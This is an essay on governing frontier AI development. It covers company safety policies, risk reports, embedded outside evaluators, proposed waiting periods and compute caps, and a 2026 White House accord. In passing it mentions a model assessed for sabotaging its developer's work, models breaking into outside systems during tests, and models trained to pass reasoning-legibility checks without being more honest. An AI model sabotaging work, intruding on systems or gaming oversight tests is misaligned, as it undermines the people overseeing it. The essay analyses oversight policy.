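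No law required either of them to do this, but governments were already applying pressure. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out in May 2024, days before a second summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month. Anthropic provided the template, but many companies published when they did because of a promise to governments.

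Four more companies later made the same promise. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, which METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Security for the model's parameters | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
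| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Companies copied the general form more readily than the parts that could stop a product. The wording can also be weak, as in xAI's policy, which describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

The practice of publishing safety frameworks will probably last, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it, and New York and the European Union have similar rules. Williams and Freund think the companies' policies served as a foundation for these laws. That influence is the best evidence so far for the race to the top, because a company can't drop a legal duty the way it can drop a voluntary policy.

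The laws let companies decide much of the content, though. Two months after METR's comparison, Anthropic dropped its own general promise to pause, but it added a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcomed the new promise as support for a race to the top. It would let Anthropic follow other developers' standards as well as raise them.

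Specific protections may have spread too. In May 2025 Anthropic began using stronger classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for content that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI introduced similar protections that July, when it launched an agent that it thought might help someone make biological weapons. The timing is consistent with imitation, but OpenAI's models were also reaching a level at which its own policy called for such protections.

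Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead, its models came close to the thresholds, and tests couldn't show whether the models had crossed them. Anthropic added the protections anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

### System cards and risk reports

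The company that raises other developers' standards isn't always the one with the strongest reputation for safety. OpenAI did more than Anthropic to establish the system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, safety tests and protections. Researchers at Google had proposed shorter "model cards" by 2019. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic issued a model card for Claude 2 that July.

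By 2025 all the leading American companies published such reports, but not always on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later, after criticism. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August. Rivalry had spread the practice but didn't make companies keep to it when they were rushing a release. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

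Risk reports are newer than system cards and go further. They assess the overall danger, including from models that a company uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to continue. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. By then Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and doing so relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic came under pressure from a competitor when Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised its tests for this threshold as too weak.

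Two weeks later Anthropic published its first full Risk Report. Williams and Freund found in March that no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. The closest thing since then has been OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other companies may feel little need to copy risk reports because they already have to give regulators in California and Europe similar information.

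Publishing the reports lets outsiders dispute them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators could often test only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

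Companies began to allow more access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluators use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. But any company could withdraw without the public finding out. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

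The next step spread much faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. By 18 September, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for embedded evaluators, according to an open letter.

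No law explains this. Rivalry probably contributed, and so did the attack on Hugging Face, which had alarmed the public and embarrassed OpenAI in particular. At the end of the month, companies also signed a White House accord in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The pledges took longer to carry out. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access. METR sent six people, who work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce, another research group, has a six-week pilot.

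The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people, gives a standard for judging these arrangements. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff, and a direct line to the board. Companies would be allowed to redact findings only temporarily and for a few reasons, such as security and privacy.

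OpenAI's programme falls short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

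Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Anthropic's arrangement has limits too, since the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. He took this framing as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge, though he was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. If he is right, competition produced the stronger pledge and the accord shaped the more modest programme that followed. Both pilots with a stated length are short, so it is too early to say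 whether the practice will last.

### When each safer company adds a competitor

People who doubt the race to the top can read the history of the same companies differently. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, whose founders were already worried about AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety.

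Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, then launched xAI in July. He argued that a system designed to be as curious as possible would be safer. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence. Its founders said they would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

Each group had a reason to distrust the existing companies, and its own company became one more for the next group to distrust. OpenAI foresaw part of this problem and promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for customers, staff and investment for years. Under the race model described earlier, such competition is dangerous because a newcomer close to the front puts pressure on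 every developer to compromise on safety, whatever the newcomer's founders intended.

It is much harder to estimate by how many months these companies have sped up AI. Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT sped it up by one to four weeks is one of the few available, and it covers only one product. Anthropic's founders include people who led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they would probably have kept building large models if they had stayed. Anthropic added another source of investment and another competitor for OpenAI.

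Competitors copy products as well as safety practices. In February 2025, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run software from a programmer's command line. OpenAI released a similar tool about two months later, in April, and Google about four months later, in June. They had taken three and eight months to follow Anthropic's safety policy with their own. One pair of examples can't establish a general rate, and both companies were already working on coding agents. But these tools help engineers build the next models, so a leading company's influence on other developers can make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

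### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

In its early years Anthropic tried to limit its effect on the pace of AI. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) said the company generally didn't publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when Claude was no longer so far ahead of what the public could use. Holding Claude back may have delayed the rush into chatbots by a few months but didn't prevent it.

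In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Several people objected that Anthropic had led them to believe it wouldn't do this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, recalled understanding from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but give customers only the second-best ones, and would wait for its competitors to move first. Some Anthropic employees replied that they knew of no such commitment.

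Nobody has produced a written promise, and the passage in *Core Views* is much weaker than one. But two people who had talked to Amodei came away with much the same understanding, so he probably described something like it as the company's intention at the time. Anthropic has clearly abandoned any such intention since, as its model was tied for best in October 2026.

The dispute resembles the later one over Anthropic's promise to pause, which many people also thought was firmer than it was. This is a particular problem for the race to the top, because competitors and job candidates have less reason to treat a company's commitments as standards if they can't tell which ones it will keep.

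### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also lead the race to the top on safety standards, which encourages other companies to join both races. He thinks this is a bad deal because Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", especially since Amodei accepts that a company can raise others' standards from second place.

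Outside assessments support the complaint about standards. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it probably graded strictly. But a year later Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems during tests, which suggests that even the top-ranked company's precautions were inadequate.

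Amodei can reply that he claims only that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, not that the industry's best practices are good enough. If better practices throughout the industry cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25%, the world would be better off but still in great danger. At the invented rate of half a percentage point a month, that reduction would offset up to ten months of lost time.

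The disagreement therefore comes down to what would make AI safe. Amodei thinks careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks very small. If so, companies already know much of what they need to do, and a company that sets a good example can get others to do it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doesn't expect this to hold for superintelligence. If he is right, the missing knowledge matters most, because competitors can't copy a solution that Anthropic doesn't have, and speeding up leaves everyone less time to find one.

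### Whether companies should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes but thinks Anthropic's commercial ambitions come first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks Amodei supports regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, for example by making competitors adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

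Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and in November he outlined a law that would go further, so it isn't quite fair to call his plan self-regulation. A rule burdens a company least if the company already follows it, but that is true of any good practice that becomes law. Legislators can adopt Amodei's proposals without letting him decide how far the law goes.

Karpf's objection to voluntary evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because they are legally required to. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed. He also expects evaluators to want jobs at the companies they inspect, since Anthropic advertises entry-level positions at around $400,000 a year.

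How evaluators have worked so far offers some support for this. METR admits that its working relationships with the companies influenced how it designed the exercise and which redactions it resisted, which is close to what Karpf predicts. Mowshowitz thinks the work of Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

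On the other side, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and revealed how much evidence the company had redacted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Evaluators can therefore tell the public things a company would prefer to keep quiet. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions.

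## Restrictions that bind every developer

The law Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require AI companies to admit outside evaluators and would limit how quickly a company could use a new model to build the next. If every competitor had to obey the same limit, a careful company could slow down without falling behind. The early-design argument assumes that a rival would pull ahead, so it would no longer hold.

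### Who could still fill the gap

If a restriction covers every developer in the world and nobody evades it, no developer gains or loses ground on the others while it lasts. The safer design therefore keeps the same chance (q) of becoming the common basis for later work. People who still object have to point to other drawbacks, such as the delay to AI's benefits or a sudden spurt of progress once the limits end.

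No real restriction will be that complete. As with one company's pause, the time gained can't exceed the lead over whoever is free to continue. Once an exempt developer catches up, it sets the pace and, if early designs persist, determines which design later developers build on. With the earlier invented numbers, a six-month pause against an exempt developer six months behind lowers risk by 6 × 0.005, or 0.03. Extending the pause by another six months gains no more time and lets the exempt developer take the lead. If that cuts the safer design's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the risk, which cancels the gain.

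Slowing down can delay the frontier by no more than stopping can. If the restricted developers work at half speed, an exempt developer seven months behind catches up after fourteen months. The frontier is then seven months later than it would have been, just as if the restricted developers had stopped for seven months.

So a partial restriction doesn't remove the early-design argument. It moves it to whoever is exempt:

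- Secret projects. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, which signed it, went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. A government that cheated on an AI agreement could have the frontier to itself.
- Smaller developers. AI laws usually apply above some amount of computing power used in training. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company that stays just under a fixed threshold could match, in two years, a model that needs eight times the threshold today.
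- Other countries, which a national law doesn't reach at all.

### What people proposed in 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to use them yet.

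Amodei went further in September and proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

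In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under such a law, the government could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without people understanding or taking part. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is a short version of this waiting period, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said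 the delay could grow over time.

Enforcing a wait requires knowing when it starts. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact parameters. For the next X days, staff could use that version only for safety testing. Any change to the parameters changes the fingerprint, so the company can't test one version and quietly use another. X would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

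Under this proposal, the developer can keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking that too, but thought developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and stockpile unused algorithmic ideas.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting how much computing power companies use for capabilities research. Each company would log everything its chips do, classify each job, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research, including safety. Under the proposal, it would move most of the 64% to serving customers and safety work.

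Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety, so a strict cap would restrict a good deal of safety research. They admit they can't define capabilities research precisely, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it can't produce large capability gains.

### How much time the proposals would gain

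Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated the effect of both limits, and Gould and Bostock used the group's model to study the wait separately.

| Limit | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait | AI can do nearly all office work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days, or about 4 months |
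| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The first two estimates come from Lifland, the third from Gould and Bostock, and the last from Larsen and Dean. Larsen and Dean use "intelligence explosion" to mean the very rapid progress that could follow once AI improves itself.

The two analyses of the wait differ less than their headline figures of two months and four months, because the two-month figure measures the delay to an earlier milestone. To see why that matters, suppose each new model takes as much work as people can do in 120 days at today's speed, and each finished model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it.

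| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 210 | 30 days |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 270 | 60 days |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 300 | 75 days |

With the wait, the company finishes the first model on day 120 but can't use it for research until day 180. By then it has done half the work on the second model at the old speed, and it does the other half in 30 days. The wait delays the second model by 30 days and each later model by more, so the total delay depends on how many models come before the milestone. Lifland's range for AI that can do nearly all office work includes Gould and Bostock's figure for superintelligence. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions, so small differences between them mean little.

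The cap gains more time than a wait because it slows research every day, while during a wait researchers can still use the previous model and all their chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research's share of computing power would fall from 64% to 15%, leaving it with less than a quarter of what it had. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, discovery would slow to about half its previous pace, since the square root of 15/64 is 0.48. Larsen and Dean still think a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

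These estimates rest on generous assumptions. Lifland's assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. A law that covered only large improvements would tempt companies to advance in many small steps. annawang addresses this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps add up.

The starting date is harder to defend. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimates that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years from the start of the process. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a fast case, took about eight months after the collapse of Enron. Once a law passes, an agency may need another year or two to write detailed rules. If superintelligence could arrive in 2027, as Christiano fears, that is much too slow. Larsen and Dean propose that companies start publishing audited figures now, so that a later law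 can adopt a system that already works. Congress could also write a fixed wait into the law, which would leave fewer details for an agency to settle.

### What the White House accord requires

The closest thing the United States has to an industry-wide rule is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight.

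On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for the controls and reviews by the boards are due in January. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

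The accord is entirely voluntary, and none of its commitments limits how fast a company trains models or uses them for research. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The six companies in the accord don't include Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model in December, or any Chinese company. The accord could still help with pacing later, because a speed limit needs auditors who know how the companies work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding, although at the launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

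### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued against binding limits in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She wrote that safety research improves when researchers can try methods on capable models and see what fails. Before large language models, they had no suitable models to test their methods on, and Belrose thought most of the theory they produced then was poor. She argued that a pause would again cut them off from the systems they most need to study.

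Belrose had a strong argument against freezing AI at the level of 2023. Amodei agrees that slowing down then "made little sense", but he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. The newer proposals also take less away from safety researchers. During annawang's wait, they are the only people in a company who can use the new model, and Larsen and Dean's cap gives them more computing power. Belrose's argument applies better to a complete stop lasting many years, because researchers will eventually learn most of what they can from existing models.

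Belrose also thought that any realistic pause would leave out some countries and wouldn't stop companies from making better chips. She expected the least cautious researchers to move to laboratories in countries without a pause, or to work for them remotely. Illegal laboratories might rent computers abroad, while legal ones looked for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. As the other countries caught up, governments would come under pressure to lift the pause all at once. Companies would then apply years of better hardware to AI, causing the kind of sudden jump in progress that is hardest to control.

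The earlier arithmetic supports Belrose for any pause longer than the exempt developers need to catch up. Shorter or milder limits fare better. A laboratory working in secret can't easily rent the enormous number of chips needed to train a frontier model, though it could do useful work on algorithms with far fewer. The size of the jump depends on how the limits end. A government could raise a 15% cap by a few points every month, and companies that had kept some research going would have fewer untried ideas waiting. But the government would have to start raising the cap before its rivals caught up, so it couldn't use its whole lead.

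### The lead over China and an agreement

American companies lead Chinese ones by three to seven months on most of the estimates given earlier. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but that is longer than the lead. He hopes export controls on chips will keep China from catching up, and Chinese companies would also have weaker American models to learn from during a slowdown. Neither effect is certain to extend the lead from a few months to two years.

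The much longer slowdown that Lifland wants would probably require an agreement with China. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to get a deal. If they failed, and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

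Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and the first step of Lifland's plan does use up some of the American lead. Two months of talks would cut a six-month lead to four. China would also have reason to prolong the talks, since it would catch up while they continued, and to refuse a deal that froze it in second place. The American threat to resume makes delay less attractive. The plan still depends on China's leaders fearing loss of control of AI more than coming second, and so far there is only slight evidence that they do.

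Each country would also have to check that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this under their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which let each side inspect the other's missile sites for thirteen years. Data centres large enough to train a frontier model are at least as hard to hide as missiles, but inspectors would have to know what the chips inside were doing. Larsen and Dean warn that a company could follow a rule on some of its chips and conceal or misreport the rest, so an audit has to account for all of them.

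Research on algorithms is much harder to inspect, because a small group can do it on ordinary equipment. Every improvement also lowers the number of chips a secret project needs. *Plan S*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore ban dangerous research as well as limit training and track chips. Over time, inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of chips and more people. An agreement lasting a few years could probably avoid the most intrusive surveillance, but one meant to last for decades might not. The governments in charge when the agreement ended might also be no wiser or more cooperative than today's.

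### Whether the plan is regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, thinks the case for limits is exaggerated. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. Constantin reports that Sacks would rather make companies pay for the harm they cause, through product liability, than have a system of government approval (*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

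In October Sacks criticised a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classed any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". After Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

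Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Capture is a reasonable worry here because audits and risk assessments take up a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Anthropic's. Karpf's concern about evaluators who hope to work for the companies they inspect also applies to the staff of an agency that can lengthen a wait or block a release.

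But the objection applies more to the audits than to the speed limit. A wait that applies only to significantly more capable models mostly delays the leading developer and gives the others a chance to catch up. Anthropic, which uses its own models heavily in research, would lose more from such a rule than most of its competitors would. Fixing the length of the wait also leaves an agency less to decide, so companies have less to influence.

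Sacks is right that a fixed threshold is a poor way to define the frontier. As chips get cheaper, more start-ups will cross it, and as algorithms improve, models below it will become more dangerous. California reduces the burden on small companies by reserving the heaviest duties in its law for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators could also make a wait depend on how well a model does in tests, so that it would apply to a small company only if its model were exceptional.

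Liability can't replace a speed limit. It gives companies a reason to avoid harms they could be made to pay for, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily brings back the original problem, because other companies remain free to continue.

### Rules that favour a safer design

Slowing every developer gains time, but companies still have to choose which design to spend it on. Governments could influence that choice directly. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect people from them, which he called differential technological development. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, builds on the idea. It recommends advancing technologies that make a dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or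 replace it by offering similar benefits with less risk, as wind and solar power do. In AI, Bengio's Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail on an agent or replace an agent in some kinds of research.

A binding rule could achieve what careful people hope to achieve by establishing a safer design early. The law would require later developers to use that design, so nobody would need to reach the frontier first to establish it. The rule might also slow AI down. Larsen and Dean say that one safeguard, a ban on "neuralese" (reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of words), would make AI development less efficient.

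In the earlier example, careful developers had to pick the safer of two designs five times in six to make up for one lost month. If a rule causes no such delay, regulators only have to be right more than half the time. But a rule has a much larger effect than one company's research, so mistakes do more harm. Suppose the rule changes the winning design's chances by 50 percentage points instead of 5. If regulators are right three times in four, the rule lowers risk by 0.5 × 0.15 × (2 × 0.75 − 1), or about 0.038. If they are right only two times in five, it raises risk by 0.015.

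Governments have done this successfully with oil tankers. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress required new tankers in American waters to have double hulls and gave owners until 2015 to retire single-hulled ones. Double-hulled ships spilled 62% less oil in tanker accidents on average, according to Yip, Talley and Jin in *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (2011). Regulators knew how a damaged hull causes a spill, and inspectors could see whether a ship had a second hull. Even so, the American rule excluded a rival design that the International Maritime Organization accepted as equally good, which had a deck halfway down the tank.

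AI regulators know much less about the systems they would have to judge. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new enough to change easily, people don't know what harm it will do, and that once they know, changing it is expensive. In September 2026, for example, a rule favouring readable reasoning would have led regulators to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, although Sol had about twice as many serious cases of misbehaviour in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. To choose well, regulators would need to compare designs at the same level of ability and know whether an advantage lasts as models improve. They would also need to know how much worse the safer design performs, since that determines how hard companies will try to get round the rule.

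Regulators could require a result rather than a particular design. For example, they could require that outside testers be able to predict a model's actions from its reasoning in a set share of cases. Unlike the tanker rule, this would leave developers free to find a better design. But developers could also train a model to pass the test without making its reasoning more honest in ordinary use. Inspectors would therefore need test cases that the developer had never seen, and enough access to the training process to check what the developer had rewarded.
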